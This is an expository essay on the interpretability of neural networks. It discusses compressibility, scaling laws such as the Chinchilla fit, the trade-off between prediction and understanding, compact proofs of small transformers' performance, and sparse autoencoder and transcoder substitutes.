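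Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand. Kolmogorov complexity is unsuitable for this because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin, which Finzi and colleagues cite. It states that any given formal system has a limit L, and that nobody can prove within the system that a particular string has a complexity above L. The limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, while large networks take up billions. A proof of impossibility would have to be about descriptions that people can use in a reasonable time.

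### Small networks and readable ones

Engineers often compress networks to save memory and computing power, for example through distillation, in which they train a small network to imitate a large one. According to Lillicrap and Kording, researchers could not readily get networks for ImageNet below about 100,000 free parameters, and even those were not readable in any meaningful sense. Lindsay, however, sees signs that more condensed, and potentially more understandable, descriptions exist. Some compressed networks work as well as the originals with a fraction of the weights, and in one study researchers could predict up to 95 percent of a network's weights from the other 5 percent.

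Whether compression makes a network easier to understand depends on what it removes. Rounding every weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the file but leaves every neuron and connection in place. Removing neurons leaves fewer parts to study, but each remaining neuron may have to perform several functions.

The most compact code for a network may not contain its weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method in which a sender and a receiver start with the same untrained network, training procedure and unlabelled images. The sender transmits the labels in batches, using the current network's predictions to keep each message short. After each batch, both train the network on all the labels sent so far. At the end, the receiver has an exact copy of the sender's trained network without being sent any weights, but understands how it works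 no better than someone who downloaded it.

A short description can also be hard to use, even when it is readable. Finzi and colleagues demonstrate this with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change in steps. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes each automaton completely. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned the automaton known as rule 15, improved slowly but steadily on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30. All three tables are equally short, but an observer with limited computing power seems unable to predict the result of rule 30.

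A longer description is sometimes more useful. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, groups of cells form shapes that move and collide in predictable ways. These shapes aren't part of the rules, and someone with unlimited computing power could ignore them. Anyone else can predict more by learning the shapes as well as the rules. Similarly, the best description of a network may be longer than the shortest one, which weakens the link between compactness and understanding.

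### How much structure generalisation requires

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite assumption to Lillicrap and Kording. They write that "structure is *compressibility*", and give the example of a pendulum, where an equation and a starting point can replace the recorded positions. The world contains many such regularities, which also appear in training data, and a network can only do well on new cases by learning some of them. Networks that generalise must therefore contain compressible structure, whereas a network trained on random labels can only memorise. Similar representations in separately trained networks would be further evidence of structure.

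The results of Yang and colleagues fit this view. They measure a quantity called regret:

R = bits needed to send the labels during training − bits needed if both sides already had the final network.

They prove that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the description length of the trained weights is at most the expected regret. A short description limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small labelled images, the correlation between regret and this gap in performance was above 0.9.

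But the theorem shows that compression leads to generalisation, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi need the reverse. The amount of compression it takes is also modest by human standards. In a standard bound of this type, a classifier with a description of L bits, trained on m independent examples, has an error rate on new data that exceeds its training error by at most

√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a billion examples and a description of ten million bits, the limit is about six percentage points. Such a network would be guaranteed to generalise well, but its description would still take up more than a megabyte. Generalisation is therefore good evidence that a network contains some structure, but not that anyone could write the structure down on a page.

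### Measurements of trained networks

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, measured how compressible language models are at different stages of training. They took Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounded each weight to one of n evenly spaced values, and found the smallest n that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. This n grew as training went on, so the models became less compressible.

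The theory behind the experiment relates compressibility to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If some combinations of weights can change without affecting the loss, there is no need to store them precisely. For a network with d weights and a small tolerated increase in loss ε, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

Here λ, the local learning coefficient, is smaller when more such changes are possible. In a classical statistical model with d parameters, none of them redundant, λ = d/2. λ is lower in neural networks, so they can be much more compressible than their number of weights suggests. Urdshals and colleagues found that, over a large part of training, the relationship between their estimates of λ and the number of values a model needed was almost perfectly linear.

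One would expect this if training fills a network with information, as Lillicrap and Kording assume. Even at one bit per weight, the largest Pythia model would take up over 800 megabytes. But rounding is a crude form of compression, and the experiment can't show whether a network has learned more rules or memorised more facts.

Finzi and colleagues estimate the information in a network from its loss during training. They take the loss on each piece of training data when it was first used, subtract the finished network's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences. This total is essentially the regret that Yang and colleagues use. If the difference averaged 0.1 bits per token over a billion tokens, the network would have absorbed about 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. This rough method usually gives a figure several times higher than a more rigorous method does. The size of the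 stored weights can overestimate the information by much more, especially for a large network trained on little data. The estimates usually rise with the computing power used in training, because larger training runs extract more structure. The most capable networks are therefore no more likely than others to be describable in a short file, even if much of what they learn is regular.

### The gas analogy

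A description can be useful even if it leaves out almost all the detail. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a single equation, pV = NkT, relates its pressure p, volume V and temperature T, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. Some neuroscientists hope to find a similar mid-level description of the brain, and researchers might hope to find one for neural networks too.

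Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to birth. Weights in a trained network aren't interchangeable either. Lillicrap and Kording add that a compact mid-level model couldn't perform rich tasks, although they accept that lossy models may help predict simpler behaviour, such as eye movements.

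The reply explains why nobody should expect an equation as simple as the gas law. But physicists don't ask as much of temperature and pressure, which don't determine the position of a single molecule, as the demand that the description perform the task asks of an account of a network. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, prefer a standard they attribute to Richard Feynman, under which people understand a physical theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. By this standard, a lossy account of a network can provide understanding even if it could never replace the network.

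Such an account can't answer questions that depend on the details. The Google DeepMind researchers compare memorised facts to the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in a gas. No average over neurons will reveal, for example, which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without tracing molecules, but they warn that compression also loses rare cases, which are often where the risks are. So Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that no short description could replace a network with broad skills, but this doesn't rule out short accounts of particular aspects of its behaviour.

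Researchers who find a short description of a network still have to ask whether its simplicity comes from the network or from the task they tested. In many experiments on animals, a few dimensions capture most of the activity of hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli prove that the complexity of the task sets an upper limit on the number of dimensions, however many neurons researchers record. If a monkey only reaches in eight directions, its neurons can show only a limited number of patterns. A circuit that researchers find in a language model by testing one narrow skill may look simple for the same reason.

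## Predicting networks without explaining them

A network that has no short description may still be predictable. Before training a language model, engineers can forecast its final loss, although nobody knows what most of its weights will do. Statisticians were arguing about the value of such predictions long before deep learning became common.

### Two purposes of a statistical model

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among people who analyse data. Some assume that the data came from a particular random process, such as a straight line plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Others treat the process as unknown and look for an algorithm that predicts the outputs accurately. Breiman thought that statisticians relied almost entirely on assumed processes, which had led them to "irrelevant theory" and "questionable conclusions", and he wanted them to use a wider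 range of tools. Deep networks are now the best-known example of the algorithmic approach.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes models by their purpose. Explanatory modelling tests hypotheses about causes, while predictive modelling aims to predict new observations accurately. Researchers in many disciplines assume that a model with high explanatory power will also predict well. Shmueli's slides from a later talk, *To Explain To Predict or To Describe?* (2019), list as a misconception the idea that the same model is best for both. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl recalls thinking that Breiman, without using the word "cause", was after a similar distinction, between describing data and modelling the process behind them. Pearl was unhappy with how much weight Breiman gave to prediction.

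A false model can predict better than a true one because prediction error has several sources. If a model learns from a random sample of data, its expected squared error on a new case is

expected error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is variation that no model could predict. Bias is the gap between the true average and the model's average prediction over many possible samples. Variance measures how much the prediction changes from one sample to another.

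Suppose a fertiliser makes plants 1 cm taller on average, and other differences between plants have a variance of 16. Everyone knows the average height of untreated plants. One researcher uses the true model, in which the fertiliser has some effect, and estimates the effect from n treated plants. This estimate has no bias and a variance of 16/n. Another researcher uses a false model in which the fertiliser does nothing, so the predictions never vary but are always 1 cm too low on average. Their expected errors for a new treated plant are:

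| Model | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, 8 plants | 16 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| False model | 16 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| True model, 64 plants | 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 16.25 |

The false model predicts better with 8 plants, and the true model predicts better only with more than 16. But however well the false model predicts, it is wrong about whether the fertiliser works. More data reduces the variance but not the bias, which is one reason complicated models do well on large datasets.

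### Forecasting the loss of a language model

Researchers predict the performance of whole networks with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

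L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five numbers come from the fit. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can predict every next word. It corresponds to the noise in the fertiliser example. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training.

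Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these values, anyone can compare two large models from DeepMind. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, so the two cost about the same. The forecasts are:

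- Gopher: 1.8172 + 0.0503 + 0.1321 = 1.9996
- Chinchilla: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.9996 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 percent, and 1.9739 to 13.9 percent.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. Making a network 1 percent larger lowers the size term by about a percent of its value. It also uses up about 1 percent of the data, which raises the data term by about b percent. At the best division these effects cancel, so that

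a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

For Gopher, the left side is 0.017 and the right side is 0.048, so Gopher was too large for the amount of data. For Chinchilla, both sides are about 0.028. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that this ratio hardly changes with the budget, because a and b are nearly equal.

This contradicted the earlier scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended in 2020 that ten times the computing power should go towards a network 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the difference partly to the learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule in every run, so their measurements partway through training underestimated how well a shorter run could do with a schedule matched to its length. To compare the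 two laws, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of about the size each favoured for 10²¹ operations. Theirs, with 2.8 billion parameters, beat the 4.74-billion-parameter model based on the earlier law. They then trained Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they measured.

### Corrections and current uses

Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they reconstructed about 240 of the training runs from a published chart by converting the colour of each point back into a loss. The formula published by Hoffmann and colleagues fitted these points badly for two reasons. Their fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. They had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The early stopping also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues'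 margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The correction changes the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters more than it changes the forecast. The original coefficients, before rounding, give a loss of 1.92 for Chinchilla, less than 3 percent below the corrected forecast. But they imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods suggested about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Later estimates also vary. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) sets the exponents in advance, fits only the coefficients, and estimates a ratio of 60 ± 38 for the Pythia models.

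The coefficients are also hard to interpret. E should depend only on how unpredictable the text is, but *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports estimates of E for C4, a collection of web text, of 0.41 with one choice of training runs and 1.13 with another. If model size and the amount of data increase together across the runs, a fit can't easily separate their effects. Several sets of coefficients then fit the known runs well, so a good fit isn't evidence that E measures anything about language.

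A more serious problem is that the formula fits known runs better than it predicts new ones. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) found that it described all of Hoffmann and colleagues' data well. But when they fitted it only to runs that used less computation, its predictions deteriorated on larger runs, which used up to 50 times more computation than the largest run in the fit. Their alternative treats training as a noisy descent into a simple bowl-shaped valley. Its loss is the sum of an irreducible part, a part due to limited size, a bias and a variance. The variance depends on batch size (the number of examples in each training step), which the older formula leaves out. In experiments with models of up to two billion parameters, this approach predicted the effect of changing the batch size, as well as losses at up to 1,000 times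 the computation of the runs used to fit it. No language model really trains in such a simple valley, but Li and Maddison got better predictions in new conditions by representing some of the causes of the loss. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) applies a similarly strict test, fitting laws to the five smallest Pythia models and checking them against larger ones.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have reproduced the law's basic result, but 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model may train a smaller one on far more data, because it will be cheaper to run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which refine a whole passage over several rounds. The exponents are similar, but for a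 given budget diffusion models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than ordinary language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses the law to work out how much computation engineers saved by switching from Kaplan and colleagues' recommendations to those of Hoffmann and colleagues.

### What a scaling law leaves open

Nobody knows for certain why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponents. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers could use before anyone could derive them. Hoffmann and colleagues mention theoretical reasons to expect exponents of about 0.5, but they measured 0.34 and 0.28. Researchers trying to derive the law have attributed the exponents to the structure of the data, to superposition, or to the architecture and learning rule, but no theory reliably predicts them in advance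 for realistic networks. Without such a theory, it is hard to know when a law will stop holding. Hoffmann and colleagues already saw signs of this when their estimates of the best network size curved slightly away from a power law at large compute budgets.

The law also doesn't predict which abilities come with a given loss. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a large collection of texts, and it averaged 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60. But it did worse in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32 percent and Gopher scored 37. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since several of the exams have only about 100 questions. Toxic language is a clearer case. The average toxicity score was 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a negligible difference. The loss is an average over all kinds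 of text, so it can fall without any change in a particular behaviour.

Nevertheless, one can see from the law, without exact calculation, that each doubling of the data reduces the loss by less than the one before. (With the corrected coefficients, a doubling cuts the data term by about 22 percent.) This meets the standard that Gao and Ganguli attribute to Feynman, so the law gives some understanding of the course of training, but not of the computation the network learns. It predicts the same loss for any two networks trained by the same recipe with equal N and D, even if their weights implement different computations.

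### Chirimuuta's trade-off

A scaling law is a simple model of a complicated network, whereas neuroscientists often use a complicated network as a model of the brain. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists who switch to such networks gain predictive accuracy but lose understanding.

One of Chirimuuta's examples is the decoder in a brain implant, which predicts an intended arm movement from activity in the motor cortex. For nearly three decades, researchers used a method that assigns each neuron a preferred direction and adds up the directions, weighted by how strongly the neurons fire. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the predicted movement is down and slightly to the left. The method depends on false assumptions, including that equally many neurons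 prefer each direction, but people can see at once how it works. Artificial networks with feedback loops now allow faster and more accurate movements, but their builders can't say how firing relates to movement.

Models of vision developed similarly. Early ones added up the light in different parts of a cell's field of view and predicted responses to dots and bars but not to photographs. Convolutional networks predict responses to natural images much better. McIntosh and colleagues trained one on the responses of retinal cells to random flicker and found that it predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well.

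According to Chirimuuta, the older models are easier to understand because researchers can draw them as circuits, they rest on explicit hypotheses, they are mostly linear, and their equations are known. Networks lack all four advantages. Researchers can use them to predict what a neuron would do if the image were different, but not to explain why the brain uses this code rather than another. Chirimuuta thinks that better analysis would make networks easier to understand, but still not as easy as the older models. Even if researchers could write out a network's equations, there would be too many nonlinear terms for anyone to see what follows from them. Chirimuuta limits the claim to systems that are complicated in this way, especially outside controlled experiments, and accepts that some models elsewhere in science are both accurate and easy to understand.

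Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with understanding the thing it represents. They agree that simple models are easier to understand, but argue that scientists want to understand the brain and can learn more about it by partly understanding an accurate model than by fully understanding a poor one.

Crook and Kästner give the example of a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two numbers, x₁ + x₂, and always adds them correctly. Alice uses 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, sometimes mixes up the multipliers, and always forgets a fifth term. Alice has a worse grasp of her model, but her predictions are better, so Crook and Kästner credit her with more understanding of the behaviour. They count three abilities as signs of understanding: making rough predictions without exact calculation, answering a wide range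 of questions, and intervening successfully.

The example shows that an easier model doesn't always give more understanding. But Alice already has a four-term formula that she can use in her head, and users of a large network have nothing like it. Crook and Kästner recognise this difficulty and propose that neuroscientists use interpretability methods to extract hypotheses from networks, then test them on brains. As evidence that this can work, they cite research on curve detectors in InceptionV1, where a few sentences describe an algorithm that involves more than 50,000 parameters. Willeke and colleagues also found that the images that most excite some neurons in a monkey's visual cortex resemble those that most excite units in InceptionV1. Both findings are encouraging, but similar preferences don't prove similar mechanisms, and the curve detectors are a small part of one network.

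Chirimuuta is therefore right about what a scientist gains from a network that nobody has analysed, and Crook and Kästner are right that the scientist can go on to analyse it. Whether the trade-off is permanent depends on how often researchers can explain accurate models the way they explained curve detectors. Chirimuuta's argument that a full equation would be unreadable doesn't settle this, because a useful account can leave out most of the equation.

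### Prediction as a test

A correct prediction supports an account most strongly when rival accounts imply a different result. Kaplan and colleagues' law and Hoffmann and colleagues' law each fit the training runs it was based on, but they implied different choices of network for the same budget, so training both networks was a good test of the laws. Accuracy on familiar cases is weaker evidence. In the fertiliser example, the false model is the more accurate one when the researcher has only 8 plants, so choosing by accuracy would mean choosing the false model.

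Interventions are especially useful for distinguishing between accounts that make the same predictions on ordinary data. Suppose most photographs of huskies in a dataset show snow. InceptionV1 might recognise huskies by their faces, or it might rely on the snow. Both accounts predict the right label for almost every photograph in the dataset. Their predictions differ for a husky on a beach, and for what happens when a researcher ablates the features that respond to snow. An account can also pass this kind of test by revealing a weakness that nobody has noticed, as when researchers predict from a circuit that a network will fail on particular inputs.

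But even predicting well in new conditions doesn't provide an explanation. McIntosh and colleagues' network carried over from flicker to natural scenes without anyone needing to know how it did so. Some neuroscientists have proposed treating the ability to predict and control the brain as understanding. Chirimuuta rejects this, and the objection seems right, since the same outputs can come from quite different computations, as with the two factorial programs. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was used to build a database of more than 200 million predicted structures, but *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that such a predictor doesn't necessarily produce explanatory hypotheses.

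Predictive networks can still help researchers choose between existing explanations. In a case Crook and Kästner describe, Kozachkov and colleagues wanted to know whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help the brain hold information in working memory. They trained networks with and without such changes. Both kinds could remember items despite distractions, but the networks with the changes coped better with the loss of connections, and their activity was more like that of a primate's prefrontal cortex. This is evidence for the hypothesis, which neuroscientists had proposed more than a decade earlier.

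## Simple accounts against accurate accounts of a network

An account of a network that leaves out small weights, as the account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 does, is easier to read but no longer exactly true. Researchers have to measure both an account's length and its accuracy to find out how much accuracy it loses as it gets shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this by turning accounts of very small transformers into mathematical proofs.

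### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one layer with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptron. Each was trained on less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs, but on average the networks answered 99.92 percent of all inputs correctly.

The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score that depends almost entirely on the number's size, rising by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1. The head turns scores into weights by exponentiating them, so a number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. If the input is 12, 50, 3, 47, then 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as 47, and about 98 percent of the total. Replacing 47 with 49 lowers the share of 50 to about 77 percent.

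The head then copies what it attends to, because each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Ablating the part of the attention score that depends on position changed average accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The whole account is therefore that the network attends exponentially more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to.

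### Turning an account into a proof

Each proof consists of a computer program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number b. The argument shows that, whatever the weights are, b is never higher than the network's true accuracy. If the account doesn't cover part of the network, the program applies a harsher version of ordinary ablation and gives that part whichever values would reduce accuracy the most.

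Gross and colleagues measure simplicity by the length of the proof, which is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure the accuracy of the account by the tightness of the bound, which is b divided by the network's true accuracy. The network is the same in every proof, so a lower b reflects a weakness in the account or in the proof.

They also measure ignorance by counting "unexplained dimensions", the numbers that someone who accepts the account would still have to look up to know everything the network does. Someone with no account would have to look up 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, or about a billion.

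### What the shorter proofs lose

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to all the networks. The longest, brute force, runs the network on each of the 16.8 million possible inputs, which is exact and requires no understanding of the network.

A much shorter strategy is called cubic because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values at each position, here 64. It treats the attention scores and the copying separately and assumes the worst-case order. It also uses a theorem to reduce the number of cases. For example, to show that the network is right about 12, 50, 3, 47, it is enough to check the sequences that have 50 as the largest number and 47 as the last, and that contain at most one of 12 and 3.

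Sub-cubic strategies can't afford to check every combination of three numbers. Most of them group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about the group. The average results were:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
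| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 0.349 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with attention matrices never multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The first simplification, the cubic proof, needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The reduction in computation from brute force to the cubic proof is even larger for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as OpenAI used to train the language model GPT-3, whereas the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88 percent.

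The averaging step shows how an insight can improve an account without making it longer. Suppose the network's margin of success is the sum of two parts, the first depending on x and y and the second on y and z, and the program can only vary two quantities at a time. When y = A, the first part contributes 10 or 11, depending on x, and the second contributes −10 or −9, depending on z. When y = B, each part contributes 0 or 1. The sum is therefore never below 0. But a program that minimises the parts separately gets −10, because it takes 0 from the first part, where y = B, and −10 from the second, where y = A, although y can't be both.

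A better program replaces the first part with its average over x, which is 10.5 or 0.5 depending on y, and adds this to the second part before minimising. The minimum of this sum is 0.5. The first part can fall at most 0.5 below its average, so the program subtracts 0.5 and gets the correct answer, 0. This works because the first part depends much more on y than on x. In the real networks, knowing which parts depend on which numbers raised the guarantee from 0.35 to 0.70 at about the same length.

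The accuracy of an account also matters when its length is fixed. Some of the proofs treat the attention score as a simple pattern based on the size of the attended number, and their guarantees were tighter for those of the 151 networks where this is closer to the truth. Across all the strategies, however, the ones that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because the researchers had used that understanding to shorten the proofs. Gross and colleagues expect some loss of this kind from any account, unless the network can be compressed without losing information.

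### How small errors compound

Much of the loss comes from parts of the network that do almost nothing. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, they multiplied the four remainders together and found that these change the difference between any two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. One step up in size changes the score by about 7, so the noise amounts to at most about a quarter of a step.

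A shorter proof has to bound this effect without multiplying out the matrices. One method multiplies the largest factors by which each matrix can stretch a vector, which gives about 4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 4, or roughly 30. This corresponds to a score difference of about 43, or six steps. Another way of measuring the size of each matrix takes less compute but gives a bound of 2,732. A proof that relied on this bound would guarantee nothing, because it is about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63.

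These bounds allow for the case where each matrix stretches the direction in which the previous matrix made its largest error. In the trained network, these directions are mostly unrelated, and the errors stay small. But using this in a proof requires a reason why it holds, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, readable reason exists.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a bound on the error e of an account after layer l:

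e(l) ≤ K × e(l−1) + new error at layer l,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 1, the bound after ten layers is 1,023. If the errors merely added up, it would be 10.

### Proofs for other small networks

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to networks with a multilayer perceptron. The networks add numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the perceptron and what comes out, but had established the link between the two only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the exact area is

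(2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is a frequency the network has learned. The area is largest when c is the right answer.

Yip and colleagues checked all inputs and found that the rectangles miss the true area by only 3 to 5 percent. Their short proof guarantees only that the error is at most 48 to 70 percent. The proof assumes that the curve always moves away from the top of each rectangle at its maximum slope, and it ignores how gaps and overlaps between rectangles cancel. They say the bound is loose because they don't completely understand this cancellation.

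A proof can also help researchers choose between rival accounts. Two earlier teams gave incompatible accounts of networks trained to combine two elements of a group, for example two ways of shuffling five objects. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues re-examined such networks in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024) and found structure that both teams had missed. In their account, the score of a possible answer depends only on the shuffle that remains after both input shuffles have been undone, which leaves every object in its original place if the answer is right.

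Wu and colleagues' program builds an ideal network that follows the account exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is above the others. It then bounds how much the real network's scores differ from the ideal ones. For 45 percent of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent and ran three times faster than brute force. For the rest, a weak guarantee could mean that the new account is false or only that the proof is loose. Wu and colleagues couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier accounts without using brute force.

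### Sparse autoencoders and replacement models

Nobody knows how to write useful proofs of this kind for large language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this an open problem and describe such proofs as "a gold standard for evaluating explanations". Researchers instead build a simplified substitute for part of a language model and test how closely it matches the original.

A common substitute is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It takes the activations h at one layer and computes

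f = φ(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂.

The list f has many more entries than h, but the function φ sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the autoencoder to bring ĥ close to h while keeping few entries of f active. If superposition is real, this should separate features that share neurons. Each entry of f is a candidate feature, and software labels it by summarising the inputs that activate it.

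A sparse autoencoder describes activations but not how the network computes them. A transcoder has the same form, but it takes the input to a multilayer perceptron and learns to reproduce the perceptron's output. Researchers can therefore replace the perceptrons with transcoders. The resulting replacement model keeps the original attention heads but has features in place of neurons.

In circuit tracing, researchers run the replacement model on one prompt and note which features become active. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output, then drop the small contributions to get a readable diagram. Because transcoders make errors, researchers can patch the replacement model for that prompt by adding back what the transcoders missed. The output then matches the original model's, but part of it comes from an unexplained correction. Ladner and Althoff (2026),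 in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that patching the model for individual inputs partly defeats the purpose of finding the mechanism.

Researchers usually measure the simplicity of these accounts by the number of active features, which can be misleading. A larger dictionary of features may need no more active ones for each input, but the reader has more features to learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer to count the bits in the description. Naming 20 active features takes about 200 bits if there are 1,000 to choose from, and about 400 bits if there are a million.

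### Measuring how well a substitute matches

Comparing ĥ with h directly is the simplest test of a substitute, but a small error in the activations may matter a lot to the output, or not at all. Researchers therefore also put ĥ back into the language model and measure the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_substitute − L_original) / (L_removed − L_original).

L_removed is the loss when the layer's contribution is set to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original network, 4.0 with the layer removed and 2.2 with the substitute. The substitute recovers 90 percent of the increase caused by removing the layer, but its loss is still 0.2 higher than the original's. That gap is about eight times the difference between the forecast losses of Gopher and Chinchilla.

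Equal losses don't prove that two models behave alike either, since they may make different mistakes. A stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities p that the original gives to each possible next token with the substitute's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q).

It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions, so it also tests whether the substitute reproduces the original's errors.

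Besides reproducing the behaviour, a circuit should be complete, meaning it still behaves like the full network when researchers ablate the same parts in both. It should also be minimal, with no unnecessary parts. These demands can conflict. Suppose a network has a backup part that only takes over when the main part fails. A circuit without the backup may work perfectly on ordinary inputs, but it is incomplete. Adding the backup makes the circuit larger.

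Researchers often score a circuit against the replacement model in which they found it, not against the original network. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares circuits only between replacements whose losses are within 0.001 of each other. Its method approximates each weight matrix by the product of two mostly zero matrices, and needs less than 1 percent of the data used to train comparable replacements such as transcoders.

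Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and perceptron matrices in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Errors accumulated from one matrix to the next, so they trained the remaining nonzero weights to predict text. This can restore the model's capability, but a retrained replacement might predict well by computing something different from the original. A good score is then weaker evidence that the account is accurate.

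### How much behaviour the substitutes reproduce

Results from 2026 suggest that a substitute's accuracy depends heavily on the layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* tests crosscoders, sparse autoencoders that reconstruct several layers from one shared set of features. In a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the reconstruction recovered more than 90 percent of the loss in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last. The crosscoder had just 1,536 features, which may be part of the reason. The paper also shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof of the kind Gross and colleagues wrote. The resulting bound is informative for a single perceptron layer but useless for the whole model.

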